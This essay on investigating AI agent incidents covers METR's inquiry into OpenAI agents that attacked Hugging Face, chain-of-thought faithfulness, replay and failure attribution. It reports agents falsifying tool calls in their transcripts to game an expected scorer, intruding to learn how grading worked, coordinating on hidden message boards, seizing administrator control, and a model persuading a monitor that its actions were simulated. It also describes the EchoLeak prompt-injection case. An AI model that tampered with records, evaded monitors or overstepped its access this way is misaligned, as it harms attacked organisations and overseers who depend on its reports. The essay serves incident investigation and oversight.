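On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside inquiry by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) four weeks later. They had planned two days on site but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI did not pay METR but supplied about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis.

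The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed. By the end, the investigators had talked with nine OpenAI researchers and had about 1,300 transcripts with the full chain of thought and 1.2 million entries from the main message board. The agents had split their files into many small entries, so the 1.2 million entries amounted to just over 70,000 messages and files.

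The investigators had much less evidence at first. On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts and then 200 more, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and found that 15 concerned the attack, but they could trace only three of those to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that roughly 30 percent of the attack messages could be traced this way, so most of the attack was missing from the evidence.

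For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The investigators learned only then that agents had successfully falsified some tool calls. If the investigators had stopped after the planned two days, they would have relied on the transcripts without knowing this.

### What the records lacked

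Each transcript had approximate start and end times, but no times for the actions in between. The investigators looked for steps where the transcript happened to show the time, for example in a web server's reply, and estimated the other times by assuming that the steps between were evenly spaced. If step 100 was at 10:00 and step 160 at 10:30, they would date step 120 to 10:10. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times, one by one, and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes of the true time.

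That test slightly overstates the method's accuracy, because the known times tend to cluster, and a time is easier to estimate when others are close by. The worst estimate was off by about nine hours. The reconstructed times are accurate enough to show that the attack grew over a morning, but not always to show which agent did something first. At least three agents seem to have falsified tool results before the one whose version spread, but METR could not rule out an error in the times.

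Other parts of the transcripts were missing. The agents worked inside containers, isolated software environments that sometimes reset to an earlier state. A reset erased the latest part of the transcript and of the agent's memory, but the agent's messages stayed on the board. One agent found its own messages there and did not remember sending them. METR estimated that resets had removed 3 to 4 percent of what the agents did after finding the board. It had calculated 7.5 percent but considered that too high, for reasons that OpenAI redacted, so readers cannot check the adjustment. Some transcripts also ended early. A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, and METR did not know why.

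The agents had also communicated outside the main board. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95 percent of their messages in Artifactory, which METR found plausible but did not check carefully. Scans of the transcripts indicated that the agents had exchanged relatively little through outside services. The evidence did not include an earlier message board, because OpenAI had replaced Artifactory on 6 July and told METR that this erased the messages. However, OpenAI wrote in its report that it had preserved the old system's storage, so some of the messages may still exist. METR saw only one transcript from before the replacement and relied on OpenAI's assurance that it was not missing any critical steps.

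### False entries

A false entry is harder to deal with than a gap, because nothing appears to be missing. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained recorded tool calls or results that did not match what had happened.

The agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected a scorer to check their transcripts to see whether they had solved the task as intended. OpenAI had set up no such check, but because the agents believed their transcripts would decide their score, they had a reason to falsify them.

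All the false entries that METR found were small, obvious tests. The agents' preparations were visible in the transcripts, and the agents discussed the results openly in their chain of thought and showed no interest in falsifying it. The investigators searched every transcript for tampering, but the search missed some cases that they already knew about. They could not exclude more skilful falsification, but argued that if it had occurred, they would have expected to find some attempts of intermediate skill too. That is reasonable evidence that large-scale falsification was rare, but it does not establish that any particular transcript is genuine.

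OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but METR found false results in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. OpenAI may have been referring to different logs, or mainly to earlier training runs. Neither report settles the matter, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. METR's account deserves more weight here because it gives a count and an example.

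### Matching messages to transcripts

The investigators' best protection against missing and false entries was having two records, the message board and the agents' transcripts. If an agent posted a message on the board, its transcript should contain the action that posted it.

To measure how complete its records were, METR took a random sample of 100 board messages from 7 to 13 July, excluding pieces of files, and had AI agents search the transcripts for the author of each. The search found the exact action behind 93 messages. For six more, it found a likely author but not the action, mostly because the transcript had already ended or a reset had erased that part. It found no author for the last one. METR concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95 percent of the board's activity, and that the records captured a bit over 90 percent. With a sample of 100, the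 share of messages traceable to an exact action could plausibly be anywhere from about 86 to 97 percent, but even 86 percent would be a very good record of the board.

Matching the two records also corrected a mistake about the word "PHASEONE" in the messages. The investigators had first taken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects, but they learned from the fuller set of transcripts that it was the name of an agent that had sent other agents hundreds of assignments.

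The method starts from messages on the board, so it cannot reveal an agent that joined the attack without using the board. OpenAI had also selected most of the transcripts by searching for the board's location. The method is much better at detecting a missing message than a false tool result that no message mentions.

Hugging Face had a third record, which the agents could not alter by tampering with their own transcripts. Its forensic analysis counted about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR relied on the companies' timelines for some technical details of the break-in. According to both METR's transcripts and Hugging Face, the agents lost access on 13 July.

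### An AI model as the reader

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read them and had to rely heavily on its work. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but its errors included leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its errors, but that nobody could have done the work in the time available without AI.

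The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. The model's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another copy of the model review the case, that copy suggested the first might have overstated the problem. Anthropic's monitor showed a similar weakness when it accepted Mythos 5's claim that everything was simulated.

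GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had carried out the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have detected them. Using another company's model would have avoided that problem, but OpenAI would presumably have had to share confidential transcripts with a competitor.

These weaknesses matter more when the model finds little or nothing. A person can check the passages it flags but won't see the ones it misses, and an early search for deception missed the false tool calls entirely. METR's finding that only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and that none did, is therefore less certain than its finding that hundreds attacked Hugging Face. The results also depended on how the instructions were worded. The main search found that at least 20 percent of agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, but earlier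 searches with looser criteria had put the figure at around 50 percent.

The agents' motive is one of the less certain findings. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the reasoning of 100 agents and labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts, and about 60 as motivated mainly by the scorer. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail, and OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. The motive matters for prevention because moving the solutions somewhere safer would do little to stop agents trying to learn how the scorer works.

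### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model, which had done most of the damage, and told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not use it either. Anthropic and the UK institute had resampled Claude, but the investigators could not do the same with this model. They could ask OpenAI for data but could not search its infrastructure.

The agreement also excluded the safeguards, the origins of the behaviour in training, and OpenAI's handling of the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the review period as 7 to 13 July. The period formally began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts came from its final week. The investigators therefore did not cover 19 July, when agents took control of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

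Some of the agreed questions led directly to the excluded ones. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain settings, which might explain why they followed requests on the board. METR could not pursue this possibility, so the only detailed account of the training comes from OpenAI.

OpenAI reports that agents had used improvised message boards during training since May. In one training run that contributed to the research model, serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply. Training had also rewarded cheating. For example, an agent that had to recreate a hidden software library found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. This explanation is plausible and unflattering to OpenAI, but it rests on trends and individual examples, whereas Anthropic had also retrained a copy of Mythos 5 to test its own explanation.

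OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Its own evidence makes this combination look less rare, since in May agents in training had already responded to impossible tasks by leaving each other messages.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised that the company had also missed several warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool detected agents probing the network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call responders advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed Artifactory, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.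 More detailed logs would not have helped much, because staff already had the evidence but did not recognise how serious it was.

OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but METR's agreement did not allow it to assess this claim. *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public*, a commentary on the discussion forum LessWrong, suggests that outsiders might never know what happened inside OpenAI before and after the attack.

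### The dispute over independence

Critics have objected more to the terms of the investigation than to the investigators' work. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of the report, *brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, one reader said that the investigators had done a great job but that OpenAI had demanded "extremely restrictive terms" and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", required by law if necessary.

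Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports a similar argument from Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI. As far as they knew, nobody had examined the incident without OpenAI's consent. They proposed a federal body modelled on the NTSB that could compel documents and testimony and bring in experts such as METR. It would investigate only incidents that met clear criteria, and the law would protect some confidential information.

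In an air accident, the equivalent would be the NTSB asking the manufacturer which pieces of wreckage it could see, working from a recorder that the aircraft had altered, and then letting the manufacturer delete passages from the report. The NTSB also depends on companies' experts under its party system, but it decides what to publish. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the chains of thought, while the private version had more than 100. METR says it marked every redaction important to its conclusions. One of the marked passages concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the research model.

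METR also disclosed that its investigators knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions and deserve credit for mentioning it, but readers cannot tell which passages would have been different. An agency with a legal right to the evidence would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

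METR has told critics that early access was very valuable despite these limits. OpenAI let outsiders in while its own investigation was under way, gave them unredacted transcripts and greatly raised the limits on how much data they could process. The inquiry improved only because OpenAI chose to help. On 3 August METR asked for a fuller set of data and offered to continue without it if that was faster. OpenAI chose to continue without it, and supplied the larger set only after the next draft again described the missing data.

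METR does not regard this as a model for a full investigation. METR had published its own proposal, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, on 28 July, the day before the agreement. It calls for much wider access, as The Decoder describes:

| What METR proposed | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
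| Complete transcripts, or the environments to recreate the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| If possible, retraining without parts of the data | Outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months of work | Six days on site, plus drafting elsewhere |

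METR accepts that a narrower inquiry can establish the basic facts sooner, and this one did. The proposal would let investigators look for causes in training, but it relies on companies' voluntary cooperation, so it would not satisfy critics who want a legal right of access.

### Keeping the recorder out of reach

Fire, a power failure or a bad sensor can spoil a flight recorder's data, but investigators can assume that the damage was not meant to deceive them. METR could not rule out deliberate deception by the agents. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator control of the system that stored it. METR thought they were unlikely to have altered the messages, because the attempts it had seen had failed and the agents had little reason to try, but an investigation should not have to rely on the agents' lack of motive.

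Agents therefore must not be able to tamper with their recorder or with whatever supplies its data. The agents could delete the logs inside their own containers, but OpenAI kept the real transcripts elsewhere, and METR found no case in which an agent had changed those afterwards. Separate storage seems to have worked, but false results still entered the transcripts because the agents had tampered with part of the system that reported the results. A secure recorder can still store false readings, as Lion Air 610's did with the angle of attack.

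After Roselawn, the NTSB argued for recording both the command and the response. A company could do the same for agents by logging each tool call as the model issues it and separately logging what the tool did, using software that the agent cannot change. A mismatch would expose a false entry, much as investigators used the Volvo's own data to check Uber's record of the car's motion. The two logs would need separate credentials, or an agent that stole one set could alter both. OpenAI is adding sensors to the machines that host the agents' environments, which could provide the second record if agents cannot reach those machines too.

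## What an input-output log can settle in a chain of agents

Even a log that no agent can alter may not contain the reason for a failure, especially if the failure began in a step that another company runs (an opaque hop).

### An invented booking

The companies and figures in this example are invented. Alder, an engineering company, has an agent that arranges staff travel. It sends requests to an agent at Birch, a travel company, which buys flights through an agent at Cedar, a ticket seller. All three companies log every request and reply.

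| Message | Content |
|---|---|
| Alder to Birch | Book a return flight from Manchester to Lisbon, 12 to 14 May, for no more than £400 |
| Birch to Cedar | Book these two flights for this passenger |
| Cedar to Birch | Booked, £520 |
| Birch to Alder | Booked, £520 |

Birch's software forwards Cedar's confirmations automatically. Alder's agent filed this one, and nobody noticed the price until the free cancellation period had ended.

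The log shows where the limit was lost, which is enough to settle many disputes. Alder stated the limit and Birch received it, but Birch left it out of its request to Cedar, so Cedar sold exactly what Birch had ordered. If the companies' copies of the log agree, none of them can easily deny its part, and Alder has good grounds for asking Birch for the extra £120. Alder can also prevent a repeat without knowing why Birch left out the limit, by programming its own software to cancel any booking over it.

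Birch still has to find out why its agent ignored the limit, or the same thing may happen to other customers. The software that condenses the agent's memory may have dropped the limit from a summary. A web page the agent read while comparing flights may have contained hidden instructions to book that airline at any price. Birch may have switched to a new version of the underlying model that treats price limits as mere preferences. Or a fare-lookup tool may have returned an old price of £380, which would have made the flights look acceptable.

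As with the Lyon hotel booking, any of the four causes could produce the same messages. Similarly, the recorded motion of the two 737s could be explained by either a pilot pressing the rudder pedal or a faulty valve.

### Why the log leaves the odds unchanged

A rule from probability theory describes how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

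The prior odds are how many times as probable one explanation is as another before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the second is true.

Suppose Birch's past incidents suggest a 30 percent chance that a stale fare was to blame and a 20 percent chance that the new model version was, so the prior odds are 3 to 2. If each cause would produce these exact messages 2 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.02 ÷ 0.02, or 1, and the odds stay at 3 to 2. They would also stay there if each cause produced the messages 90 percent of the time. Keeping the log longer or storing more copies would not help distinguish the causes either.

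The same log is strong evidence against another explanation, that Alder forgot to state the limit. The first message contains a limit, which it almost certainly would not if Alder had forgotten.

Birch needs records from inside its own system to tell the remaining explanations apart. The table adds one record at a time, on the assumption that exactly one of the four explanations is true.

| Record added | Limit lost from memory | Hidden instructions | New model version | Stale fare |
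|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| The four messages | 40% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Memory summary: the limit is still there | 1% | 16% | 33% | 49% |
| Change log: new version two days earlier | 1% | 8% | 66% | 25% |
| Tool result: £380, three days out of date | Under 1% | 2% | 13% | 86% |
| Saved web pages: no hidden text found | Under 1% | Under 1% | 13% | 87% |

The memory summary contains the limit, which nearly rules out the explanation that the limit was lost from memory. If it had been lost, it would have perhaps a 2 percent chance of appearing in the summary, compared with 95 percent otherwise. The limit is equally likely to appear there whether the cause was a stale fare or a new model version, so the odds between those two stay at 3 to 2.

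The change log would certainly show a recent update if the new version was to blame. But Birch updates its model often, so there was a 25 percent chance of finding one anyway. That makes the likelihood ratio 1 to 4, and the odds shift to 3 to 8, against the stale fare. An investigator who stopped here would probably blame the new model. The tool result then reverses the conclusion. It had a 90 percent chance of being out of date if a stale fare was the cause and 5 percent otherwise, a ratio of 18, which brings the odds to 27 to 4. The saved web pages barely matter by this stage, although they would have been valuable at the start. (The table assumes that a search would miss hidden text 10 percent of the time.)

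Real investigators rarely have such neat numbers, and causes can combine. For example, the new version might be worse at noticing old fares, and then two of the explanations would be partly true. The correct explanation may also be missing from the list, as ice was for the designers of the Boeing 777.

Many plain logs can be more informative than one. If overspending rose among hundreds of Birch's customers on the day the model changed, that would be evidence against the new version. The AAIB made a similar comparison when it searched 175,000 flights for what was unusual about British Airways 38. But Alder has only its own bookings, and only Birch could make the comparison.

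Real agents can take different actions and still produce the same output. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 three times on each of 50 simulated data problems. The agent reached the same decision all three times in 84 percent of cases but used the same sequence of tools in only 26 percent. In one case with a negative trade price, every run decided to quarantine the record, but only one called the tool that alerts a human. A log of the decisions alone would not show that difference.

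### Matching records to causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a way to decide which records an investigation needs. It adapts methods for studying human error in fields such as aviation, and sorts the causes of agent incidents into three kinds.

| Kind of cause | What it covers | In the Birch example | Records that bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and methods, the developer's standing instructions, and scaffolding (the software around the model) | New model version, faulty memory summary | Standing instructions, scaffolding logs, system documents, change logs |
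| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | Hidden instructions, stale fare | User requests, web pages, tool versions, tool states and errors |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | Ordering a flight over the limit | Chain of thought, actions, timestamps |

In this framework, system and contextual factors produce cognitive errors, which come immediately before the harm. Calling an error "cognitive" does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind. One incident can involve all three. For example, hidden text on a web page is a contextual factor, and the scaffolding's failure to filter it out is a system factor. The distinction is useful mainly because different people can fix each part.

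Ezell and colleagues list the chain of thought, the agent's actions, and the log's timestamps and identifiers as relevant to all three kinds of cause, but they list the user's request as relevant only to contextual factors. That seems too narrow, because nobody could tell that Birch's agent had misunderstood or overlooked a limit without seeing the message that set it.

The framework has been applied to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant with access to a company's emails and files. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability after they reported it. The public accounts establish the contextual factor, a malicious email in the inbox, and a system factor, the scaffolding's failure to block the email or stop the data from leaving.

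However, the public accounts do not establish which cognitive error Copilot made. It may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from the user, or it may have identified the text as malicious and complied anyway. Better labelling of outside text might solve the first problem but not the second. To tell which happened, Ezell and colleagues would want the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the chain of thought. They would also want the change log for Copilot's defences, to judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

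Their recommendations go well beyond an input-output log. Developers would store the inputs and outputs of every component, the state of each tool before and after the agent used it, and enough information to rerun the incident. The most ambitious parts are storing the chain of thought and rerunning the incident, and researchers have tested both.

### How often a chain of thought states the cause

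If Birch had kept its agent's chain of thought, the explanation might be written there. To measure how often a chain of thought includes what influenced an answer, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a note suggesting a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint evidently influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

Anthropic ran such tests in 2025 on reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), the models acknowledged the influence of some types of hint as little as 25 percent of the time. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives a figure of less than 20 percent for what appears to be the same research. Those models are now old, but *Lie to Me* (2026) found the same problem in several families of models, to widely varying degrees. The models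 were less likely to acknowledge hints that applied social pressure than hints that involved breaking a rule. They also acknowledged hints more often in their reasoning than in their answers, so a log that keeps only the answer loses some of the evidence.

At these rates, a chain of thought is useful evidence when it mentions a cause, but much less useful when it doesn't. Suppose Birch's agent would mention hidden instructions 25 percent of the time if it had followed them. Before any records came in, the odds of hidden instructions against a stale fare were 1 to 3. A chain of thought that doesn't mention them changes the odds only to 1 to 4, because 75 percent of runs that followed hidden instructions wouldn't mention them either. A search of the saved web pages that found nothing would be much stronger evidence, changing the odds from 1 to 3 to 1 to 30.

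The reason given in a chain of thought can also mislead a reader who has not seen the original request. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined what models wrote when they were supposed to stay faithful to a source document. In 65 percent of Claude Sonnet's cases, the model wrote in its reasoning that the source was misinformation, then departed from it in the answer. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without mentioning it, while DeepSeek-V3 stayed faithful in 81 percent of cases. Claude's reasoning would look responsible to a reader who did not know that the task was to follow the source.

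Chains of thought are more reliable for some tasks than others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that the reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to complete the task, but also that models may keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. An agent that has to add up fares across several flights would probably write out its arithmetic, but one that overlooks a limit may write nothing about it.

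Changing the input is a more direct way to find out what influenced a model. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this automatically. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed a short program's behavior in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed the inputs of a function in the program from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only one of 30 attempts, so the original names had evidently misled the model.

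Karvonen and colleagues also asked AI models to predict the effects of such changes from a transcript. The models did not predict better when given tools that read activations, including a natural language autoencoder like the one Anthropic used on Mythos 5. With reasoning models, many causes were hard to predict even from a visible chain of thought. For now, keeping what investigators need to rerun an agent seems more useful than keeping its activations.

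### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

To rerun its agent, Birch would need the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training that define the model. If it rents the model, the supplier would have to keep that exact version available. Birch would also need the full text that the model received, the settings, the random seed and the state of every tool, including the fares and web pages as they were that day. Khatchadourian points out that calling live tools after their data has changed tests something different from replaying stored results. But the stored results may be incomplete, because the agent may request data that nobody recorded.

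A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and normally picks one with some randomness. A seed makes the random choices repeatable. At a setting called temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so the same input should produce the same output, but in practice it often doesn't.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes sending the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

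The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. With only three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. To save time, servers process requests from many customers in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can reverse their ranking, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed does not prevent this because the seed controls only the random choices.

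The effect can change what an agent does as well as how it phrases things. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) tested 188 requests that called for a tool and found that changing the shape of the batch altered the tool call in two of them. That is about 1 percent, but agents make many calls. If each of 50 calls independently had that chance of changing, there would be about a 41 percent chance that at least one did. Across the paper's wider tests, ordinary batching gave identical text only 52.6 percent of the time when the other requests in the batch changed.

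Engineers can remove this variation. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the answers, and all 1,000 came out identical. In a separate speed test, the modified software took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports this as a 61.5 percent loss of throughput, but that figure matches the increase in time, and throughput fell by about 38 percent. Qi and colleagues instead fix the batch's shape for requests that need reproducible answers, and one version of their method added less than 1 percent to the response time compared with ordinary batching. The method works only if the hardware, software versions, numerical precision and batch size all stay the same.

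Neither method can reconstruct an ordinary run, because nobody recorded which other customers' requests shared the batch. A company that wants exact replays has to prepare for them before the run.

### What a replay reproduces

A replay is easiest to get right when it does not run the model. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a system that returns the recorded result at every step, including the model's replies. The system reproduced each of six recorded failures identically 20 times. This kind of replay is useful for testing repairs to the surrounding software, but it cannot show why the model produced those replies, because the model is not run again.

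*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reused recorded results up to a chosen step, then let the model and tools run live. It tested 536 failures of agent teams, three times each, at temperature zero. The original failure recurred in 80.8 percent of runs, compared with 68.0 percent when the whole task was restarted. It recurred all three times in only 52.4 percent of cases, compared with 41.4 percent for full restarts. An agent given the same history may therefore not fail in the same way again.

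Tools can also behave differently from one run to the next. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, repeated the recorded actions of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps, without a model. With the original settings, 42 runs matched in their printed outputs, database changes and test results. When Liu and Lu also reset the random number generator before every action, 68 matched. Most of the original mismatches were harmless differences in text. But in one case, the app stored different data in two replays because its hidden random state differed. The password-reset request and the reply were the same both times, so a log of requests and replies would not show the difference.

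Investigators can still learn a lot from reruns by comparing rates, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, instead of expecting an exact repeat. Based on Birch's records, the odds were 27 to 4 in favour of the stale fare over the new model version as the explanation. Suppose Birch corrects the fare to £520 and runs the new version 20 times from that point, and it exceeds the limit no more than once. If the new version ignored limits half the time, the chance of so few breaches would be about 1 in 50,000. The result would therefore be strong evidence for the stale fare, provided the rerun recreated everything else that mattered.

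### Finding the agent and the step

Even if Birch hands over its full transcript, somebody has to find the step that went wrong, perhaps among hundreds. Researchers have tried to automate this search, and they test their methods on failed runs in which people have labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), Who&When, a set of such runs published in 2025, contains 184 failures, 126 from automatically assembled agent teams and 58 from a team designed by hand.

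*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that AgenTracer, a system from 2025, found the exact step at fault in 37.3 percent of the failures from automatic teams and 20.7 percent of the others, or about 32 percent overall. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that found the exact step in 52.7 percent of cases and the right agent in 72.3 percent. The method maps which steps used information from earlier ones, then traces the error back through those links. It came within three steps of the right one in 71.7 percent of cases, which would save a human investigator a lot of reading.

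Newer models account for only part of this progress. Deng and colleagues also gave 2026 models the simple instructions that researchers used in 2025. When the models read the whole log at once, they found the right step less than 18 percent of the time, and the best of the older approaches reached 37.5 percent.

Attribution also depends on how much the log contains. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that at least 21 percent of the Who&When failures could not be reliably attributed, because the logs contain the agents' outputs but not their inputs. They built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failures with full records, and removed parts of the records to measure the effect.

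| Evidence | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| TraceElephant, agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant, full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, full records and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Who&When Pro, deliberately inserted errors, Deng and colleagues | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The full records nearly doubled the accuracy in identifying steps but helped less in identifying agents. This fits the Birch example, where the plain log already shows which company lost the limit but not how. Reruns added only three percentage points.

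High scores on inserted errors are a poor guide to performance on real incidents. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the right step in 90.9 percent of failures with inserted errors but only 27.1 percent of the natural failures in TraceElephant. Some of the gap is due to length, since the failures with inserted errors have about six candidate steps each and the natural ones about 27. The method also had far fewer labelled natural failures to learn from.

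Perfect accuracy may not be possible, because people disagree about where a failure occurred. In the study by Luan and colleagues, three annotators working independently all chose the same point of failure in only 73.9 percent of cases. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has several defensible attributions.

The definitions differ too. Who&When attributes a failure to the earliest error whose correction would have made the task succeed. In the invented booking, that error is somewhere inside Birch. Chen and colleagues instead blame a later agent if it was responsible for catching the error and missed it. If Alder's agent had the job of cancelling overpriced bookings, they would blame Alder, because its agent filed a £520 confirmation when it could still have cancelled for free. The log proves that both mistakes happened, but Alder and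 Birch would need their contract to decide whose job it was to check the price.

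## Recording rules for aircraft and for AI systems

Birch, the travel company in the invented booking, can explain its agent's mistake only if it kept the memory summary, the change log and the tool results. It might prefer not to keep them, since storage costs money and the records could help a customer sue. Airlines also had reasons to resist adding measurements to their flight recorders, and for years US regulators let them wait.

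### From 5 parameters to 88

| Parameters required | Airliners covered | What led to the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Designs certified before October 1969 and built before 26 May 1989 | The original standard for older designs |
| 11 | The same aircraft, by May 1994, later extended to May 1995 | Frequent failures of recorders that scratched their data onto metal foil |
| 17 | Newer designs, and everything built after 26 May 1989 | Many accidents involving wind shear, runway overruns and flight into terrain |
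| 31 | Everything built after 11 October 1991 | The same kinds of accident, and recorders with more capacity |
| 57, then 88 | New aircraft from August 2000, then August 2002 | United 585 and USAir 427 |

In its 1995 letter to the FAA, the NTSB explained that the 17- and 31-parameter rules reflected its experience of accidents and the capacity of the recorders. No single accident led to the rules. Few of the accidents in the NTSB's experience had involved a loss of sideways control, so the rules gave priority to speed and altitude over the positions of the rudder and ailerons.

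The 11-parameter rule dates from March 1987, after accident and incident files showed that 37 foil recorders, or 48 percent, had at least one measurement that was not working. Airlines had seven years to comply. According to the FAA's *Extension of Compliance Date for Installation of Digital Flight Data Recorders* (1994), the airlines' trade group, the Air Transport Association, asked for an exemption in 1991. New noise rules would soon force airlines to modify or retire many old aircraft, and they did not want to buy recorders for the ones they were about to scrap. The FAA refused at first but granted an exemption in January 1993 for aircraft due to be retired by the end of 1998. On 24 May 1994, two days before the deadline, it gave airlines up to another year to comply for the remaining noisy aircraft.

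The NTSB was disappointed by the extension but accepted that the only alternative was to ground large numbers of aircraft. The FAA complained that operators tended to delay compliance as long as possible. It also judged the risk to be remote, because the extension would matter only if one of these aircraft crashed within the year and the missing measurements would have explained why.

USAir 427 crashed less than four months later. The airline had already added the extra parameters, so the extension did not cause the gaps in the flight's data. More seriously, even the new rule did not cover the rudder.

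Recording the rudder's position was already practical. In the summer of 1993, three Air France 737s had rudder problems, and French investigators had recordings of about 206 parameters for each incident, including the positions of the control surfaces. In the United States, 79 percent of 737s were required to record only five parameters. When the NTSB investigated 12 incidents of unexplained rolling or rudder movement on American 737s, it had little more than the crews' memories to work from.

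### Seven cents a passenger

In February 1995 the NTSB asked the FAA to require records of both command and response, and estimated that upgrading an older aircraft would cost $25,000 to $70,000. Each added parameter cost about $1,000, mostly for wiring and labour, and many aircraft also needed a $15,000 to $20,000 unit to collect the signals.

The NTSB then spread the highest figure over the passengers that the aircraft would carry. It assumed 150 seats, 65 percent of them full, and three flights a day for ten years:

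150 × 0.65 × 3 × 365 × 10 ≈ 1.07 million passengers

Dividing $70,000 by that number gives about 6.6 cents per passenger, which the NTSB reported as less than seven cents. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the aircraft has ten years of service left. With only two years left, the cost would be about 33 cents per passenger, which is one reason the NTSB mostly limited its proposal to types still in production. The estimate also left out the revenue an airline loses while an aircraft is in the hangar. Even so, the cost was small compared with the price of a ticket.

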